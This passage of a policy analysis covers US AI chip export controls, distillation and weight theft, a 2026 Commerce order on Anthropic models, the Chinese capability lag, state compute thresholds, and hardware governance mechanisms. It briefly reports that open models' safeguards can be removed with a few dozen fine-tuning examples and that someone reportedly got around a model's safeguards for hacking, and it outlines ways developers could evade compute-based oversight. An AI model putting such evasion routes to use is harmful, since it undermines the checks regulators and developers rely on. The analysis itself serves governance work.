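Open weights therefore do more to increase the number of developers with good products than to help the strongest Chinese developers, which already have their own models. They also make small or covert groups a concern again, since users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can be enough. An approval rule for closed models does not prevent this, and a chip rule does little to prevent it.

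### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those blocked in the public version, without paying to train it. Distillation, by contrast, loses some quality. But the weights don't include the training data, the training software or the developer's experience, which would all help in building a successor. The stolen model falls behind as the leading developer trains new ones.

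There is much less public evidence on theft than on distillation, but one early leak shows how quickly model weights can spread beyond a limited release. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later.

Chip controls still affect what a thief can do with a stolen model. A criminal group could run the model for its own use on a few rented servers. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell it worldwide would need about as many chips as it would to sell its own model of the same size, and would also have to explain where the stolen model came from.

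### Export controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first US rule to put model weights under export control. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, so requiring a license for them would achieve little. By the estimates above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run used only about a tenth of the threshold compute, so a model can be very capable and still fall well below the threshold.

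In November 2026, BIS removed this unenforced control along with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The control wouldn't have done much to stop theft, because thieves don't apply for licenses. But it could have let BIS set security conditions when an American developer wanted to store its best weights in a foreign data center.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, went further than the Diffusion Rule, because it restricted foreigners' *use* of models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter:

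- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

The second ground fits the reported concern that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model for hacking. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor flaws that other public models could find. But the military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the government had used such grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

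The order also treated access over a network as an export, contrary to the BIS opinions on remote access described above. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Days later, it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said exporting them no longer requires a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security problems, among other commitments.

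The order is therefore no longer in force, but the statute behind it is, and the government could send another developer a similar letter. Such orders are a poor way to prevent copying. Anthropic already refused to sell access to companies in China, and the distillers allegedly used false identities to get access anyway. The order stopped them from using the two models only because it stopped everyone from using them.

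Just Security proposes putting the accused developers on the Entity List instead, which would keep them from buying H200s legally, and adding financial sanctions if they continued. This would at least penalize the companies that copy. They could still use smuggled chips, and could probably get around the listing for a while through new subsidiaries.

### Does copying defeat the chip controls?

Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, and therefore doesn't prove that chip controls have failed. Some critics argue instead that limiting Chinese developers' chips is pointless if they can copy American models. Even if Anthropic is right, an approval-bound developer still loses customers to a close rival, however that rival caught up.

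Extending the earlier example, in which B has a tenth of A's compute and algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, gives a rough estimate of how copying affects the lag. Suppose copying helps B as much as multiplying its training compute by some factor. Nobody has measured this factor, so the table shows several values.

| Value of copying | Lag if B's compute grows 2.25-fold a year | Lag if it grows 4.1-fold a year | Months added by slower growth |
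|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 months | 12.8 months | 5.0 |
| 3 times the compute | 9.3 months | 6.7 months | 2.6 |
| 10 times the compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If copying is worth a threefold increase in compute, it halves both the lag and the benefit of limiting B's chips. The critics would be right only if copying made up for nearly all of B's disadvantage. The hacking tests suggest it didn't for Kimi K3, at least in hacking. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* similarly argues that export controls in general can slow China's progress but not stop it.

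The zeros in the table are also too low in practice, because a developer can't copy a model before it is available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, but it still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. A developer that only copied would always be behind by at least the time those steps take.

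This makes distillation less of a threat to a developer waiting for approval than it first appears. Suppose developer A finishes a model and spends three months in review, and developer B needs another three months to copy it after release. B is then three months behind A, as it would have been without the review. B gets ahead only if it reaches A's level independently or by copying a third developer that released an equally good model sooner.

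A thief, by contrast, doesn't have to wait for the release. If someone steals A's model in the first month of a three-month review, B could be selling it before A is allowed to. A long approval process therefore makes security more important, and reviewers can help by testing the model on A's own servers instead of taking copies of the weights.

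## How many developers remain at the frontier, and how far behind the others are

As of late 2026, three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) make nearly all of the world's strongest AI models, and three others have enough computing power to train one. By most measurements, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind. The chip controls probably account for part of that gap, but nobody has shown how much.

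### Counting the developers

The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held practically the whole top ten in the latest ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth.

Rankings like this change quickly. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in July on an earlier version of the same index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By that ranking, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot were at the frontier and Google was behind them.

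Another way to identify frontier developers is by whether they have the hardware to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. This threshold is arbitrary, and is ten times the notification threshold in the 2023 executive order. Such a run requires about 500,000 H100e if the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The table uses Epoch AI's list of data centers, including some of its projections for the second half of 2026.

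| Developer | Largest site it uses | H100e | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Colossus 2 (shared with Anthropic and Cursor) | 1.1 million | 27 days |
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 29 days |
| Meta | Prometheus | 1.0 million | 29 days |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 820,000 | 36 days |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta (shared with OpenAI) | 740,000 | 40 days |
| Google | Four sites in and around Omaha | 510,000 | 57 days |
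| Alibaba | Zhangbei | 130,000 | 225 days |
| Huawei | Horinger | 81,000 | 361 days |

Six American developers have enough hardware, although Microsoft shares its site with OpenAI, and Google would have to link several smaller sites. Google's 15 listed sites total about 2.2 million H100 equivalents. SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft have the hardware but barely appear in the top ten, so a developer needs more than chips to be at the frontier.

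No Chinese developer on the list has a site in China large enough to pass. One might pass by renting, since the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia would be big enough if a single Chinese company had all of it. No developer on the list from any other country passes either. The Emirati company G42 owns a site that Epoch AI expected to reach 250,000 H100e in December, but OpenAI uses it. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

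Many more developers are just behind the leaders. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) have all released flagship models in 2026. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at China's domestic frontier. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

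Four years of export controls have therefore not stopped Chinese developers from competing. At most, the controls have kept them from taking the lead. Even without Chinese competitors, an American developer waiting for approval would still have at least two American rivals with models about as good as its own.

### Who hosts, owns and uses the chips

Published figures for national shares of computing power seem to disagree because some assign chips to countries by location, others by owner, and others by user. An Nvidia chip in Johor that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

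Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72% is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The similarity of the 72% and 71% figures is a coincidence. The five companies own chips abroad, such as Oracle's in Indonesia, while other companies, including SpaceX, own many of the chips in the United States. Ownership is also a poor guide to who is training models, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five owners but use several of the largest sites.

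ChinaTalk estimated use. By its count, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The world's total was about 20 million, so the Chinese share by use was 14%. Leaving out the rented chips gives 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for location. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers worked separately, so the match is reassuring, but the first warned that he would be shocked if the number were exactly right.

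All these shares are based on peak 8-bit speed, which understates China's ability to run models. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100 equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all the chips in China. Chinese developers therefore have a greater shortage of chips for training large models than for serving them.

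### One large training run

National totals can also hide how the chips are grouped. In November, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examined a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and whether their cooling fans were turning. It then estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment and combined that estimate with company statements about the chips.

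Horinger has Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2. A training run that takes three months at Colossus 2 would take more than three years at Horinger. The real gap is probably larger, because the 910C has run below its rated speed in tests.

Horinger is as big as the world's largest AI data center was in August 2024, so on this measure it is two years behind. It is also growing slowly. Epoch AI expects it to have 104,000 H100 equivalents in late December and 141,000 in early 2028, when the largest American site should have 3.7 million. Horinger would then have less than 4% of that site's capacity.

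Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger than Horinger, though, and has had about 130,000 H100e since January. Horinger is also large enough for the models that Chinese developers have been training. In theory, it could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 10^25 FLOP) in four days. Its size becomes a serious problem only if the next generation of models needs training runs a hundred times larger.

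### How many months behind

A rival's capability lag can be backward-looking, the time since the leader first reached the rival's present level, or forward-looking, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01, who draws this distinction, notes that published figures are usually backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast. But a developer about to submit a new model for approval mainly needs to know the forward-looking lag.

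Both kinds need a scale on which to compare models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows this curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates every benchmark's difficulty and slope together with every model's capability, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and an easy benchmark on which every strong model scores 95% has little influence on their ranking.

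Every model at the frontier on this index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI uses a similar method but applies it to individual questions. In an April evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

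The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report made V4-Pro look only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, almost the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, also mostly secret, V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

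CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick ones on which DeepSeek happened to do badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. On some tasks, CAISI limited how much text a model could process, which could bias the results against DeepSeek if it needs more attempts.

The disagreement was even wider over Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model's release upset the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had comforted American leaders. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

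| Model | Measurement | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

The Kimi K3 figures come from scaling01, and the ECI ones rest on a preliminary score. The figures differ so much because the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which suit K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 beat every other tested model at building web pages, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to scaling01, K3's mathematics results were behind those of a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

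K3 showed a similar weakness in the hacking tests described above. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 can fairly be said to have caught up at some kinds of coding, but not overall.

### Why the measured lag may be wrong

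Benchmarks may understate how far Chinese models lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He pointed out that Moonshot reported K3's scores at maximum effort, which usually meant generating far more text than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in similar tests. Customers who pay by the token or need quick answers would see a larger gap.

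Private tests are a partial check on this, since developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. But Chinese models don't always do worse on them. On a fully private set of office tasks, K3 scored 1,543, the second-highest result recorded, behind Claude Fable 5's 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

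Release dates are another source of error in measuring the lag. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, and thinks that American developers test for safety longer than Chinese developers do. If so, the lag between finished models is longer than the lag between released ones. A mandatory review would also shrink the measured lag by delaying American releases, even if Chinese developers hadn't improved.

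The lag also grows between releases. If a Chinese developer launches a model that is four months behind and doesn't replace it for six months, the developer will be ten months behind by the end of that time. Studies that measure the lag on launch day therefore record it at its smallest.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap between open and closed models, measured in months, seems to have narrowed during 2026. Since January, the best openly released models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used its own comparison of scores and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

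But a rival can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability, because the frontier now advances more each month than it used to. The four-month lag in open models corresponded to 8 points on the ECI. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. This suggests that the leading closed models have recently improved faster than the long-run trend.

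The newest Artificial Analysis index points to a wide gap. 祁 reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for the best OpenAI and Google models, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version of the index, but fell to twelfth after the company added more software engineering, scientific research and private questions in late October. The model had not become worse, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of tests. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it is closer to the long, difficult work that people now want from AI.

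Forecasts are also less encouraging for Chinese developers than the backward-looking figures. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and estimated that a Chinese model would match the American model Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Extending Moonshot's own trend gave a lag of 8.6 months. On the same trend lines, Chinese models never catch up, but on the older Artificial Analysis index they overtake American ones in late 2027. Both forecasts assume that the recent pace will continue. Only a few data points support that assumption, and they come from a year in which the US government changed the chip rules several times.

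### How much of the gap the controls caused

Besides export controls, the most obvious reason Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones is that they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Even without export controls, many Chinese developers couldn't have paid for a Colossus 2.

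The controls also affect how much compute a developer's money buys. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. The hardware for the original Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, though the two estimates may not include the same items. A developer short of chips also has trouble serving customers, which lowers its revenue. The controls may therefore cause some of the shortage of money.

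Talent is a weaker explanation. Scaling01 lists it among the American advantages, but Chinese researchers lead the world in AI publications, according to the Stanford report. Computing power doesn't explain everything either, since Meta has far more of it than Moonshot but fewer models near the top.

Beijing's import limits, as well as American export controls, account for some of China's chip shortage. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing's limits are keeping them out, and letting them in would raise the computing power in China by about a third.

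Chinese developers often blame a lack of chips, as DeepSeek's founder did in 2024. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) described similar concerns in the wider industry. These statements are useful evidence, but a company that is late with a model has reason to prefer this explanation.

No study seems to have compared China's actual models with the ones its developers would have trained without the controls. McGuire's calculation about the H200 comes closest. He argued that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would help its developers close the gap with the leading American models, but he didn't estimate by how many months.

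The simple model used above to calculate B's lag gives a rough idea:

months saved = 12 × ln(compute without controls ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

With algorithms improving 2.1-fold a year, the results are:

| Compute without the controls | Months saved if compute grows 2.25-fold a year | Months saved if it grows 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the actual amount | 1.7 | 1.2 |
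| 2 times | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 times | 10.7 | 7.7 |

Three million H200s would roughly double the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate, so McGuire's scenario is close to the middle row. It would save a Chinese developer four or five months, about as long as K3's lag on the ECI. That estimate is probably too high, because the model seems to exaggerate the effect of chips. It predicted lags of a year or more for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the measured lags are shorter. Three million H200s would also cost about $90 billion at $30,000 each, and Chinese companies probably wouldn't have bought that many in a year. If they had bought only enough to raise their total by a quarter, the controls would explain one or two months of the lag.

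### Why the size of the lag settles little

A four-month lag could mean the controls have worked if the lag would otherwise have been zero, though people often cite how close Chinese models are as evidence that the controls have failed. The effects are also slow to appear, because chips that arrived before a rule keep working for years. And Chinese developers may have made up for a shortage of chips by copying American models. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If better defenses against copying lengthened the lag, the unchanged chip rules would look more effective.

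tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and copied answers. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and today's lag doesn't answer that. Some of the American help would dry up if there were fewer new American models to copy, but the homegrown progress would continue.

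A large lag is equally hard to interpret. 祁 suspects that American developers are pulling ahead partly because their models now help build the next ones. The November rule on renting chips can't have caused Kimi K3.1 Pro's low score, since the model apparently existed before the rule took effect.

That rule may eventually provide better evidence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. If each new model were still as far behind the frontier at launch as before, this would add at least three months to Moonshot's average lag and at least six to its longest.

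Z.ai is a less clear case. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One of the sources partly blamed American companies' defenses against distillation for the delay, and said the chip rule could now push the launch into 2027. Because both affect Z.ai, we can't tell from its delay alone how much each one matters.

A comparison with developers that train inside China might separate the effect of the rental rule from that of the defenses against distillation. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. The defenses against distillation also apply to Meituan, but the rental rule matters much less to a company with its own cluster. If developers that rent abroad fall behind in 2027 and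 those with chips in China don't, the rental rule is the likely cause. If both groups slow down, the defenses against distillation or something else would be a better explanation.

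## Compute rules for developers in the same country

Export controls don't restrict a rival in the same country as the developer that needs approval. If a US approval rule covered Anthropic but not Meta, Meta could still buy as many Nvidia chips as it could pay for and power. Six American developers already have the hardware for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so domestic competition is a more immediate problem for each of them than foreign competition.

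A government can apply the same approval rule to every developer in its own country, which it can't do to a company in Hangzhou. It then has to decide which developers the rule covers and find any that don't come forward, and compute can help with both. The federal government has shown little interest in such a rule so far. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

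### Training thresholds in state law

The simplest tool is a law that applies to any developer whose training run exceeds a certain size. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers count their own operations, and the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

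Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report by the time of release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. No developer needs anyone's consent to release a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute to train. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also created an office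 in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The revenue test would leave a serious gap in an approval rule, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

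Congress may override the state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

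### How thresholds age

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models. It also covers more developers over time, because chips get cheaper and training runs get bigger. Raising the threshold to spare smaller companies exempts models that are even more capable, while lowering it covers a lot of harmless academic and business work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when to revise a threshold. If a new model matched the previous best results with less compute, regulators would adjust the threshold. How quickly they can do so also matters. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, lets the European Commission change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can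 only make recommendations to the legislature.

Developers can also get around a training threshold by distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller student model that falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, the developer would still count as a frontier developer because of the teacher, and a large frontier developer would still have to assess the risks of using it in-house. But the student apparently wouldn't need a transparency report, even if it were nearly as capable as the teacher.

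SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model then uses for each answer. A rival could keep its training below 10^26 operations and make up some of the difference by using more compute per answer. A rule based on the number of chips avoids this problem, since it applies regardless of how the chips are used.

### Reporting and licensing large clusters

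The United States nearly had such a rule. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for reports on any cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The link speed helps separate AI clusters from ordinary data centers. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on clusters with that peak speed and on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months. The proposal raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

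The proposal was based mainly on the executive order and partly on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization (Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, measured by their 16-bit speed. At 40% of peak, a cluster that size would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A developer with a third as many chips could complete it in just under three months, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. Using both tests is therefore much better than using either alone.

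Electricity use could reveal clusters that nobody reported. A bill from November 2026 would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The original Colossus used 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so 50 megawatts would power about 33,000, enough for a 10^26 run in about three months. The bill would thus produce a fairly complete list of the places where someone could train a frontier model, but it wouldn't show who was training one. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for the method.

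A government can identify domestic rivals through reporting rules, but it needs licensing to stop one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how reporting could develop into licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as companies already do for rocket launches. Auditors would check data centers for undeclared runs. A developer that refused to take part couldn't buy the newest chips in bulk.

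Domestic compute rules would apply the logic of export controls to companies in the same country. They would take time to affect a company that already had a large cluster, but at the current pace of construction that cluster would be well behind the largest ones within a year or two.

Belfield's plan also removes the unfairness between domestic developers by making them all wait, but the country's whole industry then loses time to foreign rivals, instead of just one company. Belfield assumes that frontier training will stay so expensive that regulators have to watch only five to ten big companies, and concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if developers could train frontier models cheaply or across many sites.

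### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A government could also require cloud companies to refuse large training runs by customers who lack approval. Such a run would stand out in billing records because 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and Egan in which the provider gets a warning when a customer reaches a certain fraction of the threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data.

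Chip-hours don't show whether a customer is training a model or serving one. Software can often tell from signs such as power draw and memory traffic. In research that Ansari cites, classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, a provider checking 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 500. Researchers also haven't systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work.

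Cutting off a customer is technically easy, and cloud companies routinely do it for other reasons. But no US law requires them to cut off an American developer that lacks approval to train a model. The identity checks in the 2023 executive order covered only foreign customers. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but doesn't cover domestic customers.

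A gatekeeping rule would also affect developers unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on other companies' data centers, while Google, Meta and SpaceX own theirs, so no provider could refuse them. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop models, so they would gain from being slow to approve a competitor's run. It would be safer for a public agency to decide and for the provider only to check that the customer has a license. The same license could then apply to companies that own their chips.

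Customers might try to hide a large training run by splitting it among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation by the think tank RAND that a customer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, which makes the pattern hard for a provider to recognize. It is still unclear whether such methods can keep pace with the training of frontier models.

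Splitting compute use across providers is less of a threat at home than abroad. A regulator can order a known American company to report its total use across all providers, and an employee who knows the total is false can tell the regulator. A company that sells its model to the public also can't hide for long that it trained one, so splitting is more useful to a covert group.

### Functions built into chips

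Regulators wouldn't have to trust developers or cloud companies so much if chips could count operations or disable themselves. Ansari rated the main proposals for such chips from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The rating "requires R&D" means that an idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Function | How it would work | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Circuits on the chip count operations and can stop it at a limit | Requires R&D |
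| Time-limited license | The chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new signed code | Requires R&D |
| Workload verification | The chip, or a processor attached to it, signs a record of what it ran | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty approval | A large run starts only when every required party has signed | Speculative |

No law uses any of these to govern AI training, but some of the parts exist. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. It also has a protected area that can prove which software the chip started with. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. RAND has described a similar scheme for AI chips, in which an expired license would cut performance to 1%.

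One metering design, by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and can disable a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. In total, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist attack.

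The alternative is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that checks everything going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable itself. A flexHEG could count operations, record which data a developer used, and prove that something had not been done. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but all of the chip's traffic has to pass through the extra processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow training.

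Inspectors could also verify a training run afterwards. The developer would save copies of the model's weights during training, and the inspector would rerun a few randomly chosen segments to check that each copy leads to the next. Repeating 1% of a 10^26-operation run would take about 700,000 H100-hours, which is affordable. But existing versions of this method aren't provably secure against a developer that fakes its records.

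Work on slowing chips down is at a similarly early stage. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) restricted an A100's memory system and cut its speed on typical AI calculations by up to 80%, but only in a simulation.

Multiparty approval is the function that most resembles the situation of an approval-bound developer. If three parties had to sign before any large run could start, a domestic rival couldn't skip approval. Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem. If the chips wait indefinitely for a signature, any party can block a run by doing nothing. If they proceed after a deadline, a developer has a reason to make sure the request arrives late or gets lost.

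### Tampering and the chips already installed

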